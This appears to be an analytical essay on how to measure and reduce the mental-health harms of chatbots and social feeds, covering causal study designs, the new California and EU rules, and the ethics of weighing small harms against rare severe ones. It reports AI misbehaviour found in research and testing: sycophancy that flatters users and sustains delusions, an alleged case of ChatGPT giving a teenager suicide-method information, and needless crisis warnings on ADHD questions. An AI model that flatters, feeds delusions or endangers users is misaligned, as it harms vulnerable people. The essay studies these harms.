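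Suppose ChatGPT caused 500 extra suicides a year among 900 million users. The total number of suicides among those users would rise by 0.6%. An error of only 0.1 per 100,000 in the assumed base rate changes the expected number by 900, so it could hide either the 500 extra deaths or 500 deaths that the chatbot had prevented.

A few dozen reported deaths can't show that there are more suicides than expected. They can't rule out an excess either, because nobody has checked the conversations of most users who died. A list of cases is more persuasive when the injury is otherwise almost unknown, which is why doctors could link the drug thalidomide to severe limb defects in newborns fairly quickly. Suicide and psychosis are far too common for a list of cases to be that persuasive. Even a delusion about ChatGPT doesn't show that ChatGPT caused the psychosis, because without it the patient might have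 had a delusion about something else.

### What a conversation can show about one person

In a single case, a saved conversation can provide evidence that population figures can't. Its timestamps show whether the user described a belief before the chatbot endorsed it. The conversation may also show the user sleeping less, writing more or becoming more certain after each supportive answer.

The chatbot's replies are also evidence of whether it contributed to the harm. The parents of Adam Raine, the 16-year-old whose death led to the 2025 lawsuit in California, allege that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods that he used, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). A chat log that confirmed such an allegation would link a particular reply to a particular act. Advice to hide a plan from family would also be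 evidence that the chatbot contributed, while repeated attempts to get the user to see a doctor would be evidence against it.

Responsibility for a delusion is often harder to divide between user and chatbot. According to Mills Rodrigo, researchers who studied the chat logs of 19 people in delusional spirals found that both contributed. They compared the chatbot to a flywheel because it sustained over time delusions that a user could set off in a moment.

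The Vanderbilt researchers judged whether a chatbot had triggered symptoms, amplified them or become the object of a delusion. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes a fourth possible role, a co-author that helps develop a harmful story. The role matters for establishing cause, because someone whose symptoms the chatbot triggered might have stayed well without it, while someone who only had delusions about it would probably have been ill anyway.

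The conversation alone is often not enough to determine what role the chatbot played. Mania can keep a person awake and talkative, so 400 messages in one night may be a symptom of an episode that had already begun. The user may never mention other possible causes, such as a divorce, a drug or a missed prescription. Relatives may have only part of the record if the person deleted conversations or used a second chatbot.

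Even a complete record doesn't show what the person would have done without the chatbot. Someone who told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts might otherwise have called a sister or visited a forum whose members encouraged suicide.

### Harmful compared with what?

In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, Tappin argues that the effect of using a chatbot depends on what people would have done instead, which researchers call the counterfactual. The effect is therefore not a fixed property of the chatbot, and to measure it across society, researchers have to compare the chatbot with whatever it replaces.

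Tappin's main example is the 2026 study in *Science* which reported that chatbots endorse users more often than people do. In its experiments, people discussed a real conflict from their lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic AI. Those who talked to the sycophantic AI became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologize. But in one experiment, the researchers had told the non-sycophantic AI to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and immoral, a response few people would get from a spouse or close friend. The study's human judgments also came from strangers on Reddit and advice columnists. The experiments therefore measured the effect of sycophancy within AI conversations, not the effect of talking to a chatbot instead of a friend.

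Experiments on loneliness show how much the choice of comparison can matter. In one that Tappin describes, people spent 15 minutes talking to GPT-3, talking to an anonymous stranger online, watching YouTube or sitting with their thoughts. Loneliness fell by about the same amount in both groups that had a conversation, and didn't fall in the other two. Talking to GPT-3 therefore looks helpful compared with watching YouTube, but no more helpful than talking to a stranger. The study had no group that spent the time with friends or family, and Tappin also criticizes some of its other methods.

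The right comparison also changes as chatbots spread, because the friend someone would once have called may now be busy talking to a chatbot. Tappin therefore wants better data on what chatbot use replaces, and for whom, from sources such as time-use diaries and experiments in which people stop using chatbots.

The argument is correct about total effects, but an evaluator can still call a reply harmful without knowing what would have happened otherwise. A pharmacist who hands over the wrong drug has made a mistake even if the patient throws it away. Clinicians working with OpenAI likewise judged whether replies were desirable without knowing what happened to the user. A developer should fix a chatbot that encourages a suicidal person to die, even if that person would have found encouragement elsewhere.

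The law sometimes makes the same distinction. California's Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, sets safety rules for companion chatbots used by children. According to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*, public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A family that sues must show that the violation caused the child actual harm. By contrast, the European Union's AI Act bans manipulative systems that lead people to decisions they "would not have otherwise taken" and that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Tappin found no explanation, in the law or its guidelines, of what to compare those decisions with.

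What users would do instead matters again when a developer chooses how to fix a bad reply. A chatbot that refused to discuss suicide at all would give no harmful replies on the subject, but some users might go to a worse forum. The developer would have to track what happened to people to find out whether the refusal saved lives.

### Designs that could establish cause

The most direct design is a randomized holdout, in which the company counts crises among users with and without a feature such as long-term memory. Random assignment should give both groups the same base rate of crises, so nobody needs to know that rate in advance.

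Studying rare outcomes requires very large groups, but a large provider has enough users. Suppose 1 user in 10,000 enters the hospital with psychosis each year, and a new safeguard prevents a fifth of these admissions. Lehr's rule gives a required size of about 3.5 million people per group, or 0.3% of ChatGPT's weekly users. But people in a holdout experiment could still use another company's chatbot, and if many in both groups did, the measured difference would shrink.

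Withholding a safeguard that the company expects to work also raises an ethical objection. A staggered release reduces the problem, because everyone eventually gets the safeguard, in random order. If one group waited three months, the comparison would cover only a quarter of a year's admissions, so it would need about 14 million people per group. Companies often release changes in stages anyway, so randomizing the order would take little extra work.

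If the company instead releases the safeguard country by country, researchers can compare the changes in admissions. Suppose monthly admissions fall from 10 to 7 per million users in the countries that have the safeguard and from 10 to 9 in those that don't yet. The extra fall of 2 per million is the safeguard's estimated effect. This assumes that admissions would otherwise have followed the same trend in all the countries, which is less certain than when the release order is random.

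A simple before-and-after comparison is even weaker evidence. When OpenAI estimated how much its October 2025 update had reduced bad replies, it didn't report a randomized group that kept the old model. The estimate also covers only what ChatGPT wrote, so it doesn't show how many injuries the update prevented.

Researchers who can't randomize can compare the same people at different times. Suppose they study 200 people admitted with psychosis and check how much each used a chatbot in the week before admission and in a week three months earlier. Sixty were heavy users only in the week before admission, 20 only in the earlier week, and the other 120 in both weeks or neither. If heavy use had no connection with admission, the first two groups should be about equal in size. The ratio of 60 to 20 suggests that the odds of admission are about three times as high during heavy use.

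This design rules out fixed differences between people, such as genes or childhood poverty, but not the possibility that illness caused the heavy use, because the illness was developing in the same period. Researchers could examine use before the first symptoms, though relatives may not remember exactly when those began. They could also study changes unrelated to any user's health, such as a long outage or the sudden replacement of one model with another.

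All these designs need a reliable record of who became ill. Chat logs rarely show this, and the hospital and death records that do rarely include the conversations. Linking the two would let researchers find out what happened to users who stopped using the chatbot, became too ill to answer a survey, or died. An independent body could match the records and remove names before any researcher saw them.

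Linking chatbot use to health records shows only a correlation by itself, since people who are becoming ill may use chatbots more. Linkage would be most useful with a randomized holdout, which would make the groups comparable, and researchers could then count outcomes from the health records. Getting enough people would be difficult. If 10,000 users consented, researchers would expect one admission a year at the rate above, and the people who refused might be the most unwell. A study of millions would probably need legal permission to use records without asking each person, and many people would reasonably object to having their most private conversations included.

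### Why an average harm has no identifiable victims

Experiments on feeds have established some average effects, such as the slight improvement in mood when people left Facebook. But they can't show which people Facebook made unhappy. A participant who felt better after leaving might have felt better anyway, because of a new job or warmer weather. Random assignment balances such events across groups, but they can still affect any one participant's mood.

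Suppose again that 12% of a feed's users are depressed, compared with 10% of similar people who don't use it. If we can rule out chance, the feed has made at least 2,000 of every 100,000 users depressed, but we can't tell which of the 12,000 depressed users they are. If the feed helped nobody, the chance that it caused any particular user's depression is 1 in 6. A court that asked whether the feed was more likely than not to be responsible would reject all 12,000 claims, including the 2,000 that were justified.

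Individual evidence can change these odds. Molly Russell's inquest had a record of the posts she saw, so the coroner could consider her case directly. Such evidence is most useful when the material is extreme and closely connected to the injury. A teenager who slowly became unhappier while looking at friends' holiday photos would have little evidence to show a court.

Legislators can limit a feature without identifying anyone it has harmed. California did this in September 2026, when it also raised the penalties for harming individual children. CBS News' *Newsom signs new laws to protect kids from social media* reports penalties of up to $1 million per child for large social media companies found negligent, but prosecutors or families would still have to connect a company's conduct to particular children. The Los Angeles Times describes another of the new laws, which bars certain platforms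 from offering users under 16 autoplay or feeds of recommended content. That law applies whether or not a child has been hurt, so it is better suited to a small harm spread over many users. But evidence that leaving a platform has an average effect doesn't show that autoplay or recommended feeds are responsible for it.

### Who holds the data and what companies must disclose

Companies hold the conversations, the classifier flags, the dates of every model change and the results of their own experiments. Hospitals and governments hold records of illness and death. Outside researchers usually have neither set of records, except for collections that users donate or a court makes public.

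European law may give them more access to ChatGPT from January 2027. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission decided that ChatGPT counts as a "very large online search engine", a category that carries extra duties under the Digital Services Act. It is the first AI chatbot with this status, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*. Its search function had about 159 million monthly users in the EU, more than three times the threshold. OpenAI will have to assess and reduce risks, including those to users' mental well-being, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

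It isn't yet clear how much of ChatGPT this covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that many conversations involve no web search. They argue that the chat function may still count as a "related system", which OpenAI would have to include in its risk assessment. If regulators decide it doesn't, researchers could get data about how ChatGPT ranks news sources but not about how it answers someone with a delusion.

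The nonprofit AlgorithmWatch is already using the Act's vetted-researcher access to study whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. Other researchers can request publicly visible data from a service. This helps them study public posts on a feed, but most chatbot conversations are private.

In the United States, the rules come mainly from the states. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, found that New York, California and Hawaii had companion chatbot laws in force by September 2026, and that nine more states' laws would take effect in 2027. All 12 laws require providers to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer users to help. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an operator in that state without a protocol for doing this may not let its companion chatbot talk to users. Only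 some states extend the duty to other emergencies, such as eating disorders or threats of violence.

Most of the laws cover only chatbots that seem human and can sustain a relationship, while five states cover any bot that simulates human conversation, apart from business tools and other exceptions. Mondaq's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now In Effect* (2026) warns that the line between a companion and a practical assistant may be hard to draw. A general chatbot that some people treat as a friend could be classified as either.

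The table compares the European rules with three state laws that require records or disclosure. The entry for Washington comes from Mondaq's *Washington's New AI Companion Chatbot Law*.

| Law | When the duties begin | What companies must record or disclose |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, as applied to ChatGPT | January 2027 | Risk assessments, a yearly outside audit, and data for regulators and vetted researchers |
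| California SB 243 | Annual reports from 2027 | Crisis referrals and suicide-prevention protocols |
| Washington HB 2225 | January 2027 | A public count of the previous year's crisis referrals |
| California SB 1119 (Adam's Law) | Mostly July 2027 | Risk assessments, a public channel for reporting incidents, and independent audits, the first for existing products by January 2029 |

Adam's Law could also preserve evidence in individual cases. An operator must keep the relevant records for at least three years if it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of chatbot conversations, or if it has warned a parent of an imminent threat. By 2028, the state's attorney general must set up a way for the public to report incidents. These rules should improve the evidence about children whose cases come to light, but they don't create a random sample of users or a comparison group.

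A count of crisis referrals is even harder to interpret. It could double because more users were suicidal, because the chatbot gained users, or because the company lowered its classifier's threshold. A company with a poor classifier might report few referrals and appear safe. To interpret the count, researchers would need the number of active users, the number of different people referred, the classifier's error rates and the dates when the company changed it. They would still need health records to find out what happened to those people.

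## Comparing the total harm and choosing whom to protect

A regulator with limited time might want to know whether feeds or chatbots do more harm in total. The system with the more shocking cases may do less harm overall. In 1985, the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose pointed out that a small risk to many people can produce more cases of a disease than a large risk to a few.

### Rose's argument

In one of Rose's examples, the risk of Down's syndrome was at least 13 per 1,000 births for mothers aged 40 or over, compared with 0.7 per 1,000 for mothers under 30. But the younger mothers had 78% of all babies and the older ones only about 1%. As a result, 51% of babies with Down's syndrome had a mother under 30, and only 13% had a mother of 40 or over.

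Rose also argued that comparing individuals can hide a cause that affects everyone. In a country where every adult smoked 20 cigarettes a day, the people with lung cancer would smoke no more than their neighbors, and researchers might conclude that the disease was genetic. Similarly, if almost every teenager uses a ranked feed, comparing depressed teenagers with happy ones may show who is susceptible but not what the feed does to all of them.

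*Public mental health from an international perspective* applies this reasoning to mental health. It cites Rose's finding that a population's average alcohol consumption is closely correlated with its rate of problem drinking. A difference of 15 ml a week in the average goes with a considerable difference in the rate. This is a correlation, but it suggests that the extremes of a population often shift with its average.

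### What a shift of 0.06 SD would do

In a trial, leaving Facebook before the 2020 election improved people's emotional state by 0.06 SD. Suppose that using Facebook lowers everyone's emotional state by the same amount, and that 5% of people would fall below some threshold without it. If emotional state follows a bell curve, the threshold is 1.645 SD below the mean without Facebook and 1.585 SD below the new mean with it, so 5.65% of people fall below the threshold when everyone uses Facebook. That is 650,000 more people per 100 million users. The trial's confidence interval, from about 0.03 to 0.09 SD, gives a range of about 320,000 to 1 million.

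These people were already close to the line, which isn't a diagnosis, so they are not 650,000 new cases of depression.

The trial covered only adult volunteers and took place during a stressful election campaign. Allcott and colleagues report that the control groups' emotional state was 0.07 to 0.09 SD worse at the end than at the start. If political posts caused part of the harm, the effect would probably be smaller in a quieter year. However, the benefit of leaving was not significantly larger for people who were more politically active. The calculation also assumes that joining Facebook has the opposite effect of leaving it, but on X, turning ranking on and turning it off did not have opposite effects.

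The assumption that everyone shifts equally makes a large difference. In every row of this table, the mean falls by 0.06 SD.

| Whose mood falls | Fall for each of them | Extra people past the line, per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.06 SD | 650,000 |
| The happier half | 0.12 SD | 0 |
| The unhappier half | 0.12 SD | 1,370,000 |
| A random tenth | 0.6 SD | 980,000 |
| The 5% already past the line | 1.2 SD | 0 |

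Nobody in the happier half is close enough to the line to cross it. The last row describes the worst outcome, because the unhappiest people become much unhappier, but it also moves nobody across the line.

Allcott and colleagues found no significant difference in the effect on happier and unhappier users, which is evidence against the rows where only one half is affected. But their result fits a random tenth of users losing 0.6 SD just as well as everyone losing 0.06 SD.

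### A chatbot estimate in the same units

OpenAI's weekly estimates imply that at most 370,000 of every 100 million ChatGPT users show signs of psychosis, mania, suicidal planning or unusual attachment to the chatbot. Even if ChatGPT had injured all of them, they would be fewer than the 650,000 people who crossed the threshold. But it makes little sense to count a slightly lower mood and a psychotic episode as one case each.

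To compare the totals, we need an outcome that both systems could cause, such as admission to a psychiatric hospital. Suppose that 1 person in 10,000 is admitted each year anyway, and that the risk doubles with each SD by which a person's mood falls. A fall of 0.06 SD then multiplies everyone's risk by 2^0.06, or 1.042, an increase of about 4%. Among 100 million feed users, yearly admissions would rise from 10,000 to about 10,425. This illustrates Rose's argument that a small increase in risk across many people can produce many extra cases.

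For the chatbot, suppose 370,000 people are at risk and 5% of them, or 18,500, receive a seriously bad reply. The chance that such a reply leads to an admission is unknown, so the table uses the 0.2% to 10% range from the earlier injury calculation.

| Chance that a bad reply leads to an admission | 0.2% | 2% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra admissions from the chatbot, per 100 million users | 37 | 370 | 1,850 |
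| Extra admissions from the feed, per 100 million users | 425 | 425 | 425 |

The feed does more harm at the low end of the range, and the chatbot does more at the high end. The two totals are equal at 2.3%. No existing study can establish whether the true value is above or below that.

Other inputs could also reverse the ranking. The 370,000 is a count for one week. If ten times as many people show signs at some point in a year, the chatbot's total exceeds the feed's once the chance passes only 0.23%. The feed's total depends on the assumption that very low mood causes the doubling of risk, but people with very low mood are often ill, and the illness may put them in the hospital. If a slight dip caused by a feed doesn't carry the same risk, the feed's total could be close to zero. Neither total subtracts the people whom the feed or chatbot kept out of the hospital.

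### Whether small losses add up

Even with perfect data, people would disagree about which harm is worse. In the toy population from the start, case A lowers mood by 0.05 SD for each of a million users, a total of 50,000 SD. Case B lowers it by 3 SD for each of 100 users, a total of 300 SD. If total harm is the sum of these losses, case A is about 167 times as bad.

Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, calls this view full aggregation. It is attractive because it treats a loss as equally important whoever suffers it. Its best-known difficulty is that enough mild headaches would outweigh a death, which many people find absurd. Opponents say this conclusion is wrong because no individual suffers the total, and each person with a headache loses far less than the person who dies.

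The opposite view, that numbers never matter, also has implausible results. Francis notes that if it were true, we couldn't say that a million people each breaking a leg is worse than one person breaking both legs. Many philosophers therefore take a position in between. Kowalczyk (2024), in *A new puzzle for limited aggregation*, says they would save one life rather than any number of fingers, but some number of arms rather than one life. Brown (2019), in *Is close enough good enough?*, calls a version of this the "Close Enough View" because, on this view, harms add up only if they are similar enough in size.

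In *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, Voorhoeve (2014) turned this idea into a rule. Each person's claim to protection is stronger the more they stand to lose. We ignore any claim that is too weak compared with the strongest claim on the other side, then add up the remaining claims and help the side with the larger total. Under this rule, saving many people from being permanently bedridden can take priority over saving one from death, but sparing any number of people a very minor harm can't. Voorhoeve would presumably ignore a half-point fall in mood if the alternative were someone's suicide.

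Full aggregators have a good reply. Suppose a death is less bad than a thousand lost arms, those arms are less bad than a much larger number of lost fingers, and so on in small steps down to headaches. If "worse than" is transitive, some number of headaches is worse than a death. Anyone who agrees with each step but rejects the conclusion has circular preferences. Francis, who assumes a middle position, accepts that it leads to circular preferences.

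The philosopher Joe Horton raises another objection, about combining groups, which he considers fatal to the middle position. On some versions of the position, two groups that should each lose to a rival group can win if they join together and their rivals do too. On other versions, a losing group can overtake its rival even though the rival gains more people with stronger claims. Hart argues in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* that this dilemma is not fatal. Defenders can also reply that any theory of aggregation has some strange results, and that circular preferences in contrived cases are easier to accept than letting someone die to prevent headaches.

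Another way to favor the 100 people in case B is to give extra weight to losses that leave someone very badly off. For case B to be worse than case A, each SD lost by those 100 people would have to count about 167 times as much as an SD lost by an average user. There is no agreed way to choose the weight. Case A would also still be worse if it had enough users, which supporters may see as an advantage because the worst off get priority without everyone else being ignored.

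### When nobody knows who will be harmed

These arguments are simplest when we know who will lose what, but before a chatbot's release, nobody knows which users it will harm. In case B, each user faces a 1 in 10,000 risk, so tail harm also looks like a small burden shared by everyone.

Francis uses the same risk in a thought experiment. We can either save one known man in California or prevent the deaths of 800 New Yorkers whom a lottery will pick from 8 million. If we judge each person's claim by the risk that person faces beforehand, the Californian's certain death outweighs each New Yorker's 1-in-10,000 risk. We would then have to save him and let the 800 die, a conclusion Francis rejects.

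But there is a strong argument for the view. Suppose a vaccine protects 100 million children from a serious disease but carries a one-in-a-million risk of death for each child. If the disease is bad enough, the vaccine is in every child's interest. A rule that considers only the children who end up dying seems to forbid the vaccine, because about 100 almost certainly will die. A chatbot that helps nearly all its users and severely harms a few might be similar, if each user's chance of benefit is worth the risk. A vulnerable user could reasonably object that the risks and benefits aren't spread evenly.

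Francis concludes that a small risk of death to each of many people can outweigh certain death for a few. If a feed only makes everyone slightly less happy, someone with a middle position can ignore that loss when lives are at stake. But if the same shift also puts 425 more people in the hospital, those serious harms count, even though nobody can say which patients the feed affected.

### Protecting the few or changing the product for everyone

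Rose distinguished between protecting people at high risk and lowering the risk of the whole population. Doyle, Furey and Flowers revisited the argument after 20 years in *Sick individuals and sick populations* (2006) and concluded that both are necessary. They also found that measures aimed at individuals had done little to protect the most deprived communities.

Which approach prevents more harm depends on the share of severe injuries that occur among users whom a company has identified as vulnerable. Suppose a safeguard halves those users' risk, and a design change cuts every user's risk by a fifth. If 90% of severe injuries occur among the identified users, the safeguard prevents 45% of injuries and the design change prevents 20%. If only 20% occur among them, the safeguard prevents 10%, and the design change still prevents 20%. At 40%, the two prevent equally many injuries. *Gains in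 life expectancy in the Australian population* notes that, for disease, targeting people at high risk can be more efficient when many of the cases arise among them.

Companies and politicians may still prefer targeted measures for other reasons. *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention* (2026) argues that targeted measures tend to attract money and attention because they help people who clearly need help. A measure that changes everyone's habits to prevent a few cases offers each person little benefit and may win little support.

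### Age checks

OpenAI has estimated ChatGPT users' ages since January 2026. *Age prediction in ChatGPT* lists the signals it uses, including conversation topics, times of use and the age of the account. Accounts that seem to belong to someone under 18 move to ChatGPT for Teens, which has extra safeguards.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's age-classification system had at times classified about 12% of minors as adults. At that rate, it would misclassify about 12 million of the roughly 100 million users under 18 each week. In Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*, testers asked roughly 1,000 questions over seven days from several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. They mentioned middle school and said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this in its replies, but none of the accounts moved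 to the teen version.

The system also mistakes adults for teenagers. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who were put in teen mode and objected to giving more personal details to get out. They have to send a selfie or government ID to the company Persona, which deletes it within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or age estimate. If the system misclassified 1% of 900 million adults, 9 million would have to choose between proving their age and using a restricted product.

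Even a perfect age check would not help most of the adults in the hospital and support-group cases. It would be more useful against a harm that is much more common among teenagers, but only if the teen version is safer.

### Crisis referrals and alerts

For a Common Sense Media test, three psychiatrists chose 201 messages that should prompt a referral to help. Testers sent these messages from accounts registered to 13-year-olds, both before and after the teen version launched in August 2026.

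| Share of replies that | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the user to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave any of these or a general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Suggested talking to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The share of replies that named a hotline fell from 63% to 3% for messages about depression. ChatGPT offered crisis resources in reply to 27 of 30 messages about ADHD, none of which needed them. Teenagers who often see an unnecessary hotline number may stop noticing it.

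These results don't show that the teen version made ChatGPT more dangerous. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, and the fall from 77% to 74% is small enough to be chance. The clinical reviewers judged much of the advice sound. Referring a teenager to a parent may also do more good than naming a hotline.

Alerts to parents did worse. Testers held explicit conversations about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, and no parent received an alert. Accounts with weeks of test conversations produced four alerts in total. OpenAI says accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, and that most of the testing may have ended before then (Los Angeles Times, *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds*, 2026). Common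 Sense Media replied that some of the accounts had been linked for longer. Its testing institute is partly funded by the OpenAI Foundation, which makes bias against OpenAI somewhat less likely.

An alert can also do harm. One of the invented teenagers in the test lived with an abusive father, and alerting a parent like him could put a real child in danger. Engadget's *ChatGPT can reach out to a friend if you're at risk* describes Trusted Contact, which lets adults choose someone for OpenAI to notify. A trained reviewer checks each case before OpenAI sends the message, and the contact doesn't see the conversation. These measures reduce false alarms and protect some privacy, although the reviewer still learns about the user's crisis. Trusted Contact can't help people who have nobody to choose or don't want anyone to know.

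There is better evidence that companies can improve the replies themselves. OpenAI estimated that bad replies about suicide and self-harm fell by 65% in real use after its October 2025 update. It had also begun sending sensitive conversations to safer models and had made crisis lines easier to reach, so the estimate doesn't show how much any one measure contributed, or whether injuries fell.

### Limits on long sessions

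Since some models become less safe as conversations grow longer, a time limit could help. ChatGPT currently only suggests breaks. In nearly 2,000 messages to the teen version, Common Sense Media's testers saw two reminders, both in conversations of more than 150 messages. They saw none in three-hour sessions with close to 400 messages, because they had split those sessions across several chats. Parents can also set hours when the app shuts down, but a teenager can get around this by changing the device's time zone.

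A strict limit would be harder to avoid, but it could cut someone off in the middle of a crisis and would inconvenience everyone who uses a chatbot for a long programming task. Making the model safer in long conversations avoids both problems. OpenAI says its models remained more than 95% reliable in long conversations that it chose for their difficulty.

### Changing the ranking

A new ranking reaches everyone on a feed, so no one has to identify the vulnerable users. The five systems that Stray and colleagues tested reduced affective polarization slightly, but several changes that were more obvious have failed. *Opinion dynamics* (2025) reviews experiments in which showing Facebook and Instagram users fewer posts from like-minded sources, or fewer reshared posts, did not reduce polarization.

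Rose warned that when a measure is applied to everyone and each person stands to gain only a little, a small side effect can outweigh the benefit. Rose's example was a trial of clofibrate, a cholesterol drug that seems to have killed more people than it saved, although fatal complications affected only about 1 person in 1,000 a year. *Combating Disease Mongering* criticizes people who adopted Rose's argument for forgetting this warning.

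Hiding toxic posts, which sounds harmless, may be a similar case. In the trial by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, symptoms of depression and anxiety worsened by 0.15 SD. If that happened to every user of a platform, about 1.7 million more people per 100 million would exceed a symptom threshold that 5% had exceeded before. Even the possibility is a good reason to test a new ranking on a random sample of users before giving it to everyone.

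### Making chatbots less sycophantic

Sycophancy seems to affect ordinary users as well as those at risk of delusions. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments, with a total of 1,604 people, in which sycophantic replies changed what people believed about a dispute and what they intended to do about it. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), people repeatedly discussed personal dilemmas with a sycophantic AI. Afterward, they expected it to be harder to make friends and family understand them, and they were less inclined to keep discussing the dilemma. These experiments measured beliefs and expectations, so they don't show that anyone's friendships ended.

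A less sycophantic model could therefore reduce both kinds of harm. A person developing a delusion would hear some disagreement, even if no classifier had flagged the conversation and the person had no psychiatric history. The company wouldn't need to check anyone's age or read anyone's messages.

Making a chatbot less agreeable would mainly hurt the people whom the agreeable version helps. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined what users wrote about ChatGPT's sycophancy. Many complained, but some valued its validation and used it as an accessible form of therapy. A developer could try to remove the false agreement but keep the warmth, since a chatbot can be kind to a frightened person without confirming that the neighbors are spies.

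If that only partly works, the developer still faces the ethical disagreement. Suppose that, among a million users, a less agreeable version spares 100 people a fall of 3 SD but makes 100,000 others slightly less comfortable, a loss of 0.05 SD each. Someone who adds up every loss would keep the old version, because the new one would cause a total loss of 5,000 SD to prevent one of 300 SD. Someone who thinks that slight discomfort can't outweigh a psychotic episode would release the new version.
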